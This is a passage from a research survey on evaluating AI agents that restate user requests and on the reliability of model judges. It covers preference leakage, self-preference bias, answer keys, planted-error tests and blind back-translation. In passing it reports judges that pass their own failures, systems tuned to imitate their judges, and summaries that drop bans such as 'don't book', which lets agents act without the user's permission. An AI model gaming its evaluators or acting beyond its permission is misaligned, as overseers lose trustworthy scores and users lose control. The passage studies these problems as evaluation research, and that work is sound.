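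Their leakage score compares a copy's win rate when its own teacher is the judge with the average of its win rates under both teachers. If a copy wins 62 per cent of contests under its own teacher and 38 per cent under the other, the average is 50 and the score is (62 − 50) / 50, or 24 per cent. The researchers average this score over the two copies. With Mistral 7B as the smaller model, the score was 23.6 per cent for GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4 per cent for Llama and Gemini, and −0.1 per cent for GPT-4o and Llama. The larger Qwen 2.5 14B showed a similar pattern. GPT-4o and Llama may favour the same answers, in which case the score would miss any bias they share, because it measures only disagreement between judges.

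For GPT-4o and Gemini, the researchers also varied how closely the judge was related to the model that wrote the training answers.

| Relation of the judge to the writer of the training answers | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The writer had itself been trained on the judge's answers | 19.3–22.3% |
| Another model in the same series | 8.9% |
| A model from the same family but another series | 2.8% |

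Much of the effect seems to come from presentation. In a follow-up test, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5 to 9.0 per cent when another model rewrote the answers to remove their characteristic style, and neutralising the format had nearly the same effect. Showing the smaller model a few example answers in its prompt, instead of training it, produced no leakage. A restater that works only from a prompt may therefore be less exposed, unless it is the same model as the judge.

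Later studies have mostly tested the simpler case in which a judge scores its own work. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 questions from clinicians and then rank all eight answers to each. On average, a judge placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other seven judges did, with gaps from 0.32 to 2.94 positions across judges. Hiding the models' names did not prevent this, and the average gap was 1.26 when the scoring criteria were removed. These gaps only measure disagreement with other models, because physicians had not finished their review. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) adds human labels and six unrelated control judges, and still finds that judges favour related models in most pairs.

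Checking one requirement at a time is closer to how someone might score a restatement. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) used instructions that software can verify, such as "no commas". Among outputs that failed a requirement, they compared how often a judge wrongly passed its own with how often it wrongly passed those of unrelated models. Eleven of the 12 judges passed their own failures more often, but the difference was statistically significant for only two. On programming tests, GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to pass its own failures as those of unrelated models, but 97 per cent of its verdicts were correct, so that ratio comes from a small share of errors. A majority vote among five judges from different model families reduced the bias but didn't remove it.

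Several studies found little or no bias. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, reports no significant bias for any of three judges after controlling for output quality. *LeMat-Synth* (2025) corrected for human scores on a text-extraction task and found that only one of four judges clearly favoured its own model family. In *CoEval* (2026), leaving out judges from the same vendor as the model being tested changed no rankings and moved scores by at most 0.016. The bias evidently varies, so evaluators can't correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount.

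Ordinary differences in strictness between judges can shift scores as much as circular evaluation does. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) reports a small pilot in which replacing a Claude Haiku judge with a stronger Claude Sonnet raised the measured rate of added claims from 0.25 to 0.56 on Haiku's own answers and from 0.26 to 0.41 on a Llama model's. Haiku may have favored its own answers, but it judged both models' answers more leniently than Sonnet did.

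The choice of model to write the test items also affects how judges rank. *RankJudge* (2026) ranked 21 judges on conversations generated by GPT-5.5, then again on conversations generated by Claude Opus 4.7. GPT-5.5 fell from second to seventh place as a judge and Opus rose from eleventh to third, while the other judges barely moved.

### Dietz's conditions for trusting a model judge

Dietz (2026), in *LLM-Judge-as-a-System*, sets out four conditions for trusting a model judge's scores. The judge must be independent of the system it scores, sharing no model family, prompts or training signal with it. It should answer narrow questions that people can inspect, not give an overall impression. The evaluation should rest on human-made material, such as an answer key, that a model couldn't reconstruct from the request alone. And people must keep checking the judge on new systems, because evidence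 that it agreed with humans on old ones goes out of date.

Dietz argues that a judge's success undermines the first condition. Researchers show that the judge agrees with people on current systems, none of which contain the judge. Developers then build the judge into their systems, which improves them. The next systems therefore differ from those on which the researchers tested the judge, and even if nobody cheats, the judge's scores partly reflect how well each system imitates it.

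The usual remedies are to vary the prompts, hide the labels or use several judges. Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, also suggest reserving a model family for evaluation, or taking a majority vote that excludes any judge related to the system. Dietz later argued that systems can incorporate all such safeguards. For example, a developer can train a system against a whole panel of judges as easily as against one. The University of New Hampshire's *When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component* makes the same case and adds that judges from different families still share training text. It concludes that only human judgement remains independent of the system.

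This warning is persuasive for a field that optimises against the same judges for years, but less so for a single test of a restater whose developers have never used the judge. Developers can build a judge's safeguard into their system only if they have access to it or guess it well, and Crucible's results at TREC 2025 suggest that guessing can fail. Some of its runs used the judge's check for facts with questions that Crucible had written itself. The two runs with the highest coverage of the hand-written key, 0.348 and 0.342, skipped this check.

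Human judgement can also be absorbed, because developers can train a model on old human verdicts, as Mitra and colleagues did to make their automated evaluator. Dietz's point holds best for new verdicts on new outputs, which is why the fourth condition requires people to keep supplying them.

### A different model as the author of the answer key

Writing answer keys by hand is slow, so it matters whether a model can write them without making the evaluation circular. *DoGMaTiQ* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) generated keys from retrieved documents. The model summarises each document and writes questions and answers from the summary. The pipeline then merges duplicates and keeps the 20 best questions on each topic. The researchers used these keys to rank 59 systems from TREC 2025 and compared the result with the ranking from hand-written keys. Ten of the systems were versions of Crucible running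 on Llama, which made them well suited to testing for circularity.

When Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the keys, the two rankings agreed with a tau of 0.734, and Crucible's scores did not stand out. When Llama wrote them, the ten Crucible systems got inflated scores and tau fell to 0.319. The researchers attribute Claude's result to grounding the questions in documents and using a different model family from the system's.

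The comparison supports the second explanation better than the first, because Llama's keys also came from documents. But Llama's questions were less tailored to the person asking, so the effect of model family is hard to separate from the effect of question quality. The researchers expect the inflation to return if Crucible runs on Claude. If they are right, the protection lasts only as long as the system's developers and the evaluators choose different models.

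These rankings also all relied on the same automatic matcher to decide which reports contained which answers, whether people or models had written the key. When people did the matching as well, the rankings from Claude's and Llama's keys both agreed with the human ranking at a tau of 0.505. Claude's keys were clearly ahead only on a version of tau that gives more weight to the top systems, at 0.383 against 0.287. Using a different model family therefore prevented a visible distortion in the scores, but it improved agreement with people much less than the first comparison suggests.

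### What carries over to restatements

The mechanism behind Clarke and Dietz's result also applies to restaters, which can use a judge as a component, for example by rewriting their text until the judge passes it. In the earlier example, where 200 of 1,000 restatements were unfaithful, the independent judge passes 760 faithful restatements and 40 unfaithful ones on the first attempt. If every further attempt has the same odds, 5 per cent of the restatements that eventually pass are unfaithful. True fidelity has risen from 80 to 95 per cent, but the judge's score is 100 per cent.

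The judge that shares the restater's rule passes 180 unfaithful restatements along with the 760 faithful ones, so true fidelity is only 81 per cent. This judge's score is also 100 per cent, so the developer can't tell from it whether the rewriting fixed most of the errors or hardly any.

The closest figures come from translation, which must also preserve a text's meaning. *MITRA-Swarm* (2026) used one model judge to guide the choice of translations and another to produce the reported scores. The first judge scored the output 1.9 to 6.8 points higher than the second in all 12 conditions, on a standard scale of translation quality. Part of that gap may be because the first judge gives higher scores in general. But the gap varied so much between conditions that subtracting a fixed amount would not have corrected it.

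Translation researchers commonly use a second scorer, but this doesn't fully solve the problem. *Adding Chocolate to Mint* (2025) calls the problem metric interference and finds that it also affects scorers correlated with the one used to choose the output. *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation* (2025) therefore used one scorer only for selection, reported results from several others, and added human ratings for English to Japanese.

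The sizes of these effects probably do not carry over to restatements. A restatement is usually much shorter than a report or a medical answer, which leaves less room for the style and formatting that drive preference leakage. Checking whether a ban on booking is present also requires less subjective judgment than ranking eight good answers. But most of the search results concern how systems rank, and a ranking can stay the same when every system's score is inflated equally. Someone testing a restater often needs to know how many of its restatements are wrong, and uniform inflation distorts that count as much as any other kind.

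A model judge can also err in the opposite direction. *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026) compared human and model ratings of interpretations of what people had said. The judge marked down inferences that people accepted, because the speaker had not stated them, and gave top marks to some interpretations that mostly echoed the speaker's topic. If the same holds for restatements, a judge could reject the thoroughly reworded but faithful version of the Lisbon request and pass the near-copy that omits the ban.

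None of these studies isolates the case where the restater and the judge misread a request in the same way. Hiding names or neutralising style would not help in that case, because the two models would still agree on the content. To measure it, someone must establish the correct reading of each request before either model sees it.

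## Fixing the right answer before the model restates the request

An evaluator who invents the request can settle its correct reading in advance. They list what an imaginary user wants, then write the message that user would send. The list is the answer key, and the restater never sees it. Since nobody has to interpret the request to produce the key, a misreading that the restater and the judge share can't become the standard. A shared misreading can still affect the scoring, so the judge's questions should be as narrow as possible.

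### From the key to the request

The first step is to split the user's intent into items that a restatement could keep or lose separately. "Three hotels in Lisbon" contains two items, because a restatement could get the number right and the city wrong. The whole Lisbon request has six: the number of hotels, the city, the dates, the price, the wish to be near the conference centre and the ban on booking. The answer key should also mark which items are firm and which are preferences, because turning one into the other is an error.

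An entry for a ban needs more detail than one for a price. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses four fields to describe a condition that blocks an action: whether the action must stop, what would lift the block, who can lift it and what to do in the meantime. For the Lisbon request, the entry would record that the assistant must not book, that a go-ahead lifts the ban, that only the user can give it, and that the assistant should send the list and wait. A judge can then tell "don't book yet" from "don't book at all".

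Next, the evaluator writes the request from the key. The request may not match the key, so someone who hasn't seen the key should read the request and list what it asks for. If the key lists three nights but this reader thinks "14–17 May" means four, the evaluator should reword the request or mark the item as open to both readings.

The restater then receives only the request. The answer key can leak in unexpected ways, as Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026) found while building the benchmark described in *claimcheck*. Each test item's name recorded how the researchers had made it, and in early runs their software included this name in the prompts for one of the two methods they were comparing. A judge that relied on the name could have gotten the right answer from it. The researchers removed the names and replaced the results because they couldn't tell whether the leak had raised or lowered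 the scores.

### Scoring each item

The judge decides separately whether the restatement keeps, drops or alters each item. Suppose the restater writes: "Find three four-star hotels in Lisbon for 14–17 May under €120 a night, near the conference centre. The user may want to look over the options before booking."

| Item in the key | In the restatement | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Three hotels | Three hotels | Kept |
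| In Lisbon | In Lisbon | Kept |
| 14–17 May | 14–17 May | Kept |
| Under €120 a night | Under €120 a night | Kept |
| Near the conference centre if possible | Near the conference centre, as a requirement | Altered |
| No booking until the user agrees | A remark that the user may want to look first | Altered |
| Nothing else | Four stars | Added |

For the last row, the judge works from the restatement back to the key, matches each condition to an item there, and counts any unmatched condition as an addition. Without this row, the judge can miss serious errors. In one of Stojanovska and colleagues' tests, the question was when the book *The Calamity Club* came out, but the subagent received a request for the release year of the most notable film with that title. This restatement would have received full marks under a key that listed only the title and the release year.

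The ban on booking shows why "altered" has to be a separate verdict. The restatement still mentions booking, so a judge that only looks for the topic would pass it, but a subagent could read it and book anyway. Sun and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a reviewer notes that nobody has approved sending a document outside the company. The handoff to the next agent mentions the missing approval but describes it as a formality that shouldn't hold up the deadline.

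The researchers fixed the four fields for each task, confirmed that a reviewing model had spotted the block, and then had a model write the handoff. Handoffs that copied the record always preserved the block. Light summaries weakened or lost it in 25 per cent of cases, and compression through several simulated handoffs did so in 97 per cent. The tasks were synthetic and some conditions pressured the model to carry on, so these percentages don't estimate failure rates in ordinary use. The scoring was also mildly circular because it relied partly on status labels from the model that wrote the handoff. To check it, the researchers had five other model judges score 240 handoffs without seeing those labels.

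A single error makes a restatement unfaithful, so the example is unfaithful even though it keeps four of six items, or 67 per cent. Item-level averages therefore make a restater look better than it is. If a restater keeps each of six items 95 per cent of the time, and the losses are independent, it keeps all six in only 74 per cent of restatements. It makes sense to report both the item-level average and the share of restatements that keep every item, and to break the average down by kind of item so that good results on dates and prices don't hide bad results on bans.

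### Testing the judge with planted errors

The evaluator can also use an answer key to test the judge. They take restatements known to be faithful, edit some so that each gets one item in the key wrong, and ask the judge to sort the faithful from the unfaithful. The evaluator knows the right verdict in every case because they introduced the errors.

If every unfaithful text in this design contains an edit and no faithful text does, a judge can get a perfect score by detecting edits. It might, for instance, react to a clumsy join between two sentences without comparing the restatement with the request. To prevent this, the evaluator adds meaning-preserving controls, which are texts reworded without changing their meaning, so the right verdict on them is still "faithful".

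| Item | Edit that changes the meaning | Edit that preserves it |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | 14–17 June | From 14 to 17 May |
| Price | Under €210 a night | For less than €120 a night |
| Location | Near the conference centre | Close to the conference centre if possible |
| Booking | Book the best one | Don't reserve anything yet |

Amster and colleagues' benchmark applies this to formal specifications. Each of its 3,234 rows pairs a requirement in English with a formal statement that may or may not express it. The rows come from 62 textbook programs with contracts in Dafny and from competition mathematics problems stated in the proof languages Lean, Isabelle and Rocq. The formal statement is faithful in 1,854 rows, of which 1,029 are controls and 825 are untouched originals.

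A judge that only detected edits would pass all 825 faithful rows without the controls, but only 825 of 1,854 (44 per cent) with them. It could still flag all 1,380 unfaithful rows, which would give it an average of 72 per cent across the two groups. Because a judge that understands nothing can reach a respectable average, the results should separately report the share of controls each judge passes.

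### Showing that an edit preserves the meaning

A control is useful only if its meaning is unchanged. One of the Dafny programs swaps two integers, and its contract has two separate conditions, that the first variable ends up with the second's old value and that the second ends up with the first's. The control joins these conditions with "and", which keeps the meaning the same. One unfaithful version makes the contract apply only when the first integer is zero, and another requires both integers to stay as they were. A third leaves the contract alone but changes the English to ask the program to assign the second integer to the first.

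For Dafny, the researchers kept a control only if the verifier proved the new contract equivalent to the old one. They also rejected any contract whose conditions the verifier could prove false, since equivalence would then be trivial. For Lean, they required a separate proof for each control. For Isabelle and Rocq, they used five rules of logic that hold for any statement P, such as the equivalence of "not not P" and P, and justified each rule once. Proving each control separately catches software that applies a rule wrongly, but it depends on a program finding a proof every time.

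The labels on the unfaithful rows are less well supported. Negating a statement always contradicts it, but changing a number or loosening an inequality could occasionally leave the meaning intact, and the researchers did not prove that it never does. The benchmark also has limited variety. Negations make up 92 per cent of the unfaithful rows in Isabelle and 83 per cent in Rocq, and they are the easiest errors to catch. About 45 per cent of the faithful rows in those languages only add logical structure that leaves the meaning unchanged, such as double negatives. A judge that learns to ignore double negatives will correctly accept many of these rows, but may still reject a faithful paragraph of English that has been freely reworded.

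Ordinary English has no verifier. One partial substitute is for an evaluator to approve a few harmless rewriting rules once, such as writing "3" for "three" or changing the order of independent sentences. Rules this safe allow only small edits, while rules that allow larger ones can change the meaning. For example, replacing "14–17 May" with "three nights from 14 May" settles a question the request left open.

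Another substitute is to turn both texts into search conditions and run them on the same hotel database. If the results differ, the meaning has changed, but matching results don't rule out a change. For example, if every Lisbon hotel under €120 in the database has four stars, adding a four-star requirement won't change the results. No search will show whether the restatement kept the ban on booking.

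The remaining option is for human readers to compare the two texts without knowing which edits the evaluator meant to be harmless. This is slow but works for every kind of item. It is also hard to skip when a model writes the controls, because Chataigner and colleagues found that models sometimes deleted content when told only to change a sentence's voice.

### Drift-Bench++ and errors that software can confirm

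*Beyond Oracle Communication* (Zhang, Chao and colleagues, 2026) presents Drift-Bench++, which tests whether agents can work out what users want when their messages are incomplete or wrong. It uses execution to verify planted errors. Testing whether a restatement is faithful is a different problem, but it also needs a fixed intent and a text that departs from it in a known way.

The researchers started with tasks from WebShop, a simulated online shop, and from the retail and airline parts of τ²-bench, a test of customer-service agents. They turned each task into a list of conditions, such as "price, at most, 20 dollars". A model then wrote a message to the agent containing one of eleven kinds of fault, and the message had to pass three checks:

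1. Two models from different families compared the message with the true conditions and had to identify the same change.
2. Software confirmed that the values that should appear in the message did, and that the hidden ones did not.
3. Software carried out both the true conditions and the conditions as the message stated them, and compared the results.

The result the third check requires depends on the kind of fault.

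| Change in the message | Required effect | Equivalent in the Lisbon request |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves a requirement out or makes it vague | More options qualify | "Within my budget" for "under €120" |
| Adds a requirement | Fewer options qualify | Four stars |
| Replaces a value | Different options qualify | June for May |
| Adds irrelevant talk or asks indirectly | The same options qualify | A story about last year's conference |

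The first two rows match the definitions of too loose and too strict. In one example, a shopper wants black jeans of a particular cut and size for under $20, and 14 products qualify. If the message says "options that fit my budget" instead of giving the price, 25 qualify. The last row supplies the set's meaning-preserving controls.

The checks rejected 31 per cent of the WebShop messages, 47 per cent of the retail ones and 48 per cent of the airline ones, leaving 2,543. Some of the rejected messages may have been fine, because the researchers dropped anything they couldn't confirm. Still, the rejection rates are high enough that a model told to make a particular error probably can't be relied on to make that error and no other.

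The model that wrote the messages also served as one of the two judges in the first check. The second judge and the execution step should catch many of its misreadings. But the process keeps only messages that both judges interpreted the same way, so using the set to compare judges would probably overstate how well those two models perform.

In the main experiments, the simulated user could also change their mind partway through without saying so. The researchers reran some agents with these changes switched off. The table gives average task scores out of 100 for an agent that never asks questions and for a simple agent that does.

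| Agent and user | WebShop | Retail | Airline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks, goal can change | 52.5 | 49.9 | 46.6 |
| Asks, goal can change | 54.8 | 67.6 | 55.3 |
| Never asks, goal fixed | 61.6 | 73.4 | 56.9 |
| Asks, goal fixed | 62.5 | 86.9 | 62.5 |

The best agents in the main experiments reached 58.0, 71.6 and 59.5. Asking helped a lot in retail but hardly at all in the shop, at least when the goal stayed fixed.

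More important for testing restatements, the researchers separately counted the points an agent earned without first recovering everything the user had left unsaid. In WebShop with changing goals, these made up 31.4 of the simple asking agent's 50.6 points. An agent can evidently do fairly well without fully understanding the request, and the final score alone would not show this.

### Rules that disappear from summaries

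Both of these benchmarks plant their errors, but Salle and colleagues used answer keys to measure errors that models made on their own when summarising long coding sessions. One of their keys came from ProgramBench, in which an agent rebuilds an existing program from scratch. The task sets three rules: the agent must not copy the original program, must not use the internet, and must make the new version an original piece of work. The rules appear only once, at the start, so they stay in the agent's context only as long as the summaries repeat them.

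On average, the first summary dropped 0.92 of the three rules, even though the model was instructed to include constraints that should persist. The average rose to 1.93 by the tenth summary and 2.65 by the thirtieth. Each summary builds on the one before, so a lost rule has no obvious way to return. Across all compactions, GPT-5.3-Codex dropped an average of 2.73 rules per summary and lost all three in 80 per cent of summaries. GPT-5.4 dropped 1.76, and Claude Opus 4.6 dropped 0.51 and never lost all three.

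Even with the key, a model (Claude Sonnet 5) had to judge whether each rule was present, but this was a question that a person could check. The model saw one summary at a time alongside the original task, and was told to search the whole text and count a rule as dropped unless the summary stated it. One of the researchers labelled 110 summaries without seeing the model's verdicts. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect), was between 0.80 and 0.96 for the three rules. In 16 of the 21 disagreements, the model had passed a rule that the researcher thought was missing, so the model may have slightly undercounted the dropped rules.

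The study's figures from real coding sessions, including the sixfold gap between feature requirements and instructions on process and scope, rely on a weaker answer key. The users had not listed what they wanted, so Claude Sonnet 5 extracted a list of constraints from each conversation, quoting the user's words for each one. It did this without seeing the summary, which is a useful precaution, and then judged whether the summary kept each constraint. GPT-5.6 Sol repeated the judging and agreed on 89 per cent of the constraints.

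But the second judge worked from the first model's list, so the agreement can't show that the list was complete. The same was true of Hao and colleagues' human graders. If Sonnet tends to miss the same passing remarks as the model that wrote the summary, more was lost than either judge reported.

Agents don't always violate a constraint that a summary has dropped. In the real sessions, half of the dropped constraints never became relevant again. Among constraints that did, agents violated 29 per cent of the dropped ones and 19 per cent of the preserved ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In ProgramBench, agents also violated dropped constraints about twice as often as preserved ones, but again there were too few violations to be sure. The scores therefore measure how faithful the summaries were. Measuring the effects of an unfaithful summary requires a behavioural check,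 such as Wang and colleagues' test of whether an agent deletes emails after a compaction.

### Are invented requests realistic?

Invented requests are probably tidier than real ones. An evaluator working from a list of six items tends to write a message that mentions all six, while a real user might mention the price in the middle of a story about last year's trip, correct it two messages later, or assume the assistant remembers it.

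Evaluators can reduce this problem by starting from real work. *π-BENCH* (2026), a benchmark for personal assistants, has 100 tasks for five simulated users, including a pharmacist and a law trainee. The tasks draw on experts' actual routines, and each opening request leaves out things the user wants. People carried out every task, wrote reference solutions and checked that each checklist item was necessary. This gives a much more believable answer key, but preparing 100 tasks this way takes a lot of expert time.

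Drift-Bench++ instead checked whether the kinds of fault it plants occur in real use, by examining 16,596 sessions from a working agent product, each with at least two user messages. Among the sessions on which two model judges agreed, 23.7 per cent showed some mismatch between what the user had asked for and what they wanted, and all four families of fault appeared. This is decent evidence that the faults are real, but it doesn't show that the benchmark has them in the right proportions. Its scores are therefore better evidence of which faults an agent handles badly than of how often it will fail in ordinary use.

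### What if a model writes the key?

The risk depends on whether the key or the request came first. If a model invents a key and then writes the request from it, the key can't be a misreading of the request. The request may still express the key badly, in a way that related models understand but people don't, which is another reason to have a person read the request without seeing the key.

If a model extracts the answer key from an existing request, the full problem of shared misreadings returns. The best automatic checklist method that Zhang and colleagues tested missed almost half of the human checklist items, even though it worked from broad criteria that people had written.

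*The Coverage Selection Gap* (2026) separates two reasons for such omissions. The model may never generate a criterion, or it may generate it and then leave it off a short list. The paper concludes that the second is the main limit, and that searching for criteria in structurally different ways adds more coverage than generating more of them. If this holds for requests, a model could propose a long list of candidate criteria and leave the choice to a person. But the person should write their own list first, because the ban on booking is easy to forget after reading twenty plausible suggestions about hotels.

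### Errors that nobody foresaw

The most serious limit is that evaluators can plant only the errors they think of. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) illustrates this with a system that answers questions by querying a database and withholds answers it rates as doubtful. The researchers planted eight kinds of error in correct answers, 60 of each. The system withheld every planted error of the four kinds that ordinary software checked and 70 to 90 per cent of those that a model judge checked, but only 43.7 per cent of the wrong answers that the model had produced itself.

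Even the high figures overstate how well the system performs, because it also withheld a third or more of the correct answers that the researchers had not altered. The researchers recommend publishing detection rates for planted and real errors side by side. A judge that catches nine in ten errors planted in restatements could well miss half of the errors a model actually makes when it restates a request.

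The restater's own output is the best source of errors to add. A person can read a random sample of real restatements next to the requests, without the key, and note anything that would bother the user. Suppose one restatement has the price limit as "under €120 in total" and another includes an instruction to send the user's name and travel dates to every listed hotel. A judge with the six-item key should catch the first error under price. The second breaks none of the six items, and a judge might dismiss it as a detail of how to search, so the next version of the key needs an entry on what the assistant may share.

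## Separating the reader of the restatement from the request

An answer key specifies what the request means, but a judge can still misread the restatement. Suppose the request includes "Don't book anything yet", but the restatement is only "Find three hotels in Lisbon for 14–17 May under €120 a night, near the conference centre if possible". A judge that has read the request may take "find" to mean "find but don't book" and pass the restatement. A subagent that has never seen the request has no reason to read "find" so narrowly.

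One remedy is to split the work between a blind reader and a judge. The blind reader, a person or model that hasn't seen the request, says what the restatement asks for, and the judge compares that account with the request. If the restatement is in another form, such as code, the blind reader turns it back into the form of the request, which researchers call back-translation.

### Why a judge finds the request in the restatement

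Amster and colleagues designed their tool, claimcheck, around this problem. It checks whether a formal specification expresses a requirement written in English. They argue that a model told that a program should sort a list is primed to find sorting in the specification, which makes it too likely to approve. Telling the model to ignore what it was told may not remove this bias.

Expectations sway judges in other tasks. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, had judges decide whether an AI agent had completed a task. The judges could run code, query databases and inspect files. Adding one false sentence, which said that an expert had already reviewed the work and reached the opposite verdict, overturned up to 40 per cent of the verdicts that a judge had otherwise got right. In 67 to 75 per cent of the two Claude judges' reversals, the judge had investigated and reached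 the correct conclusion before deferring to the note. A note asserting a fault had far more effect than one asking the judge to look for it.

The analogy is loose, because a request describes what the restatement should contain, not what it does contain. Also, the bias that matters for restatements is towards approval, and on four of the five datasets false notes of success did less damage than false notes of failure. Still, the study suggests that what a judge has been led to expect can bias it even when it has the means to check.

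Withholding the request from whoever reads the restatement is more reliable than asking them to disregard it, because a warning may not remove the request's influence. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany et al., 2026) examined judges that could see an earlier score. On the one combination of model and task where the study tested remedies, neither an explicit warning nor step-by-step reasoning reduced the earlier score's effect.

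### How the two steps work

For the restatement without the ban on booking, the check could go like this:

1. The blind reader receives the restatement and writes: "The recipient should list three Lisbon hotels for 14–17 May at under €120 a night, preferably near the conference centre. The text doesn't say whether the recipient may make a reservation."
2. The judge receives this account and the request, and looks for any difference that affects what would satisfy the user. It now has to compare "doesn't say whether" with "Don't book anything yet".

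In one of claimcheck's examples, a program should remove the front element of an array. The specification had the right form but one wrong index, so it described the array without its last element. The blind reader reported that the last element was removed, and the judge flagged the mismatch with "front". A reader who expected the front element to be removed could easily have missed the wrong index.

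### What claimcheck measured

Amster and colleagues tested the tool on their benchmark of formal specifications. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the blind reader, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the judge. Haiku's prompt listed logical structure that carries no meaning, such as double negatives, and Sonnet's prompt listed harmless rewrites and common kinds of mismatch.

Two direct judges served as a comparison. In both, Sonnet received the requirement and the specification in a single call and answered yes or no, but only one included Sonnet's list of rewrites and mismatches. The scores are macro recall, the mean of the share of faithful items passed and the share of unfaithful items flagged, so a judge that passes everything scores 50.

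| Method | Lean | Isabelle | Rocq | Dafny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct judge | 79.7 | 81.5 | 79.6 | 84.0 |
| Direct judge with the list | 83.2 | 85.3 | 83.0 | 88.9 |
| Blind reader, judge also sees the specification | 84.8 | 87.2 | 83.5 | 91.7 |
| Blind reader, judge sees only the account | 87.9 | 91.3 | 88.0 | 93.1 |

Claimcheck scored 8.2 to 9.8 points higher than the plain direct judge and 4.2 to 6.0 points higher than the direct judge with the list. The smaller gain better measures the effect of splitting the work, because it excludes most of the effect of the extra information in the prompt. The split also caused some new errors. On Lean, claimcheck corrected 148 mistakes made by the direct judge with the list, but made 91 that this judge had avoided.

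Most of claimcheck's gain over the direct judge with the list came from passing more faithful items. On Lean, the share of faithful items passed rose from about 70 to 87 per cent, while the share of unfaithful items flagged fell from 95.9 to 88.4 per cent. At those rates, if 200 of 1,000 items were unfaithful, claimcheck would raise about 135 fewer false alarms but miss about 15 more errors. That is a poor trade if each missed error could be an unwanted reservation. On Dafny, both shares rose.

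This result is odd for a method meant to stop judges from approving too easily. The likely reason is that claimcheck both translates code into English and hides the requirement from the translator. The researchers changed one part of the tool at a time to see what each contributed.

| Change to the tool | Effect |
|---|---|
| Skip the translation and compare the requirement with the specification | Macro recall falls by 2.8 to 6.0 points |
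| Show the blind reader the requirement | Macro recall falls by 0.8 to 3.0 points, and the share of unfaithful items flagged falls by 6.0 to 8.8 |
| Show the judge the specification as well as the account | Macro recall falls by 1.4 to 4.5 points |

When Haiku could see the requirement, the judge passed at least as many faithful items as before but missed more of the unfaithful ones. One would expect this if the reader were writing the requirement into its account, so it is the best evidence here for hiding the requirement from the reader. Translating the code into English probably explains much of the drop in false alarms, since two English sentences are easier to compare than a sentence and a block of code. Restatements already in English would gain little from that step.

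Blinding doesn't guarantee that errors will be caught. An earlier system, Clover, also had a model describe a specification without seeing the original description. According to Amster and colleagues, Clover's check accepted all 60 of the correct originals but rejected only 40 to 70 per cent of each class of incorrect ones on a single attempt.

The gain also depends on the judge. Compared with plain direct verdicts from the same judge, the two-step version scored 18.6 to 25.2 points higher with GPT-5.6 Luna, 6.2 to 27.5 points higher with DeepSeek V4 Pro, and only 0.6 to 3.9 points higher with Gemini 3.7 Flash, the strongest judge tested. With Gemini, it was also within a point of direct verdicts with the list. Gemini's plain direct verdicts beat the full tool with Sonnet on three of the four languages, so an evaluator may gain more from a better judge than from a second step.

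These comparisons probably understate how much blinding can help, because they used the weaker variant in which the judge also sees the specification. Gemini also started at 91.4 to 94.8, which left little room for improvement.

### Testing for a built-in rule

Claimcheck's list of harmless rewrites could have made its evaluation circular. Some entries described the rules the researchers had used to create the meaning-preserving controls, so the judge might have passed those controls by matching them to the list, without comparing meanings.

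To test this, Amster and colleagues removed some of the shared rules from the prompts and ran the tool again. For Lean, Isabelle and Rocq, they removed the two rules that add an always-true condition or an always-false alternative to a statement. These rules had produced more than half of the controls in each of these languages. Macro recall changed by at most 0.8 points in any language, so the tool wasn't relying on the list as an answer key.

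The same test works for any judge whose prompt contains rules:

1. Mark each rule in the prompt that also generated test items or guided the restater.
2. Remove those rules and leave the rest of the prompt alone.
3. Run the judge on the same items, and compare its verdicts on the items those rules affected.

Suppose an evaluator creates controls by swapping synonyms, such as "reserve" for "book", and the judge's prompt contains a line calling synonyms harmless. If the judge starts rejecting "Don't reserve anything yet" after the evaluator deletes that line, its earlier score depended on having the answer in its prompt. The evaluator can test the rule "Keep the task, leave out remarks on procedure" the same way. If many more restatements fail without it, the earlier pass rate reflected the rule.

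Looking at the affected items separately is important because an overall score dilutes the change. On Lean, the two deleted rules had produced 196 of the 631 faithful items. If only those items were affected, a fall of 0.8 points in macro recall would mean the judge passed about 5 per cent fewer of them. That is still small, but the same overall fall could hide a much larger change in a smaller group of items.

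The test can't remove what a model learned in training. Most capable models treat "P and true" as equivalent to P without instruction, and a model may likewise have learned to treat instructions about procedure as unnecessary. A stable score shows that the judge didn't need the written rule, but the judge and the restater may still share an unwritten rule from training.

### Where back-translation lost to a direct judge

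Yu, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Mathesis*, got a less favourable result. Models translated problems from China's university entrance exam into Lean, and people labelled whether the translations were faithful. The researchers compared three automatic checks with those labels, using DeepSeek-V3 in every role.

| Check | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct judge | 73% | 100% | 0.85 |
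| Back-translation | 93% | 50% | 0.65 |
| LeanScorer, the paper's own method | 94% | 89% | 0.92 |

The meaning of these figures depends on which verdict counts as positive, and the paper isn't entirely clear about this. It uses "false positives" for bad translations that get through, which suggests that "faithful" is the positive verdict. In that case, for every 100 faithful translations, the direct judge passed all 100 along with about 37 unfaithful ones, while back-translation passed 50 along with about four unfaithful ones. That would make back-translation a much safer check, though it rejected half of the faithful translations. F1 doesn't count correct rejections of bad items, so it favours the more lenient direct judge.

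However, according to one sentence in the paper, back-translation misses many inconsistencies. This fits the opposite reading, in which "unfaithful" is the positive verdict. On that reading, back-translation missed half of the errors and the direct judge caught them all.

On the likelier reading, back-translation rejected many faithful items, even though claimcheck's main benefit was accepting more of them. This may be partly because claimcheck's prompts specify which differences don't matter. The exam problems can also be long, with many conditions, and a judge looking for a close match would object to each one that a back-translation might drop or reword. Also, the unfaithful exam items were real model errors, whereas most of claimcheck's were planted.

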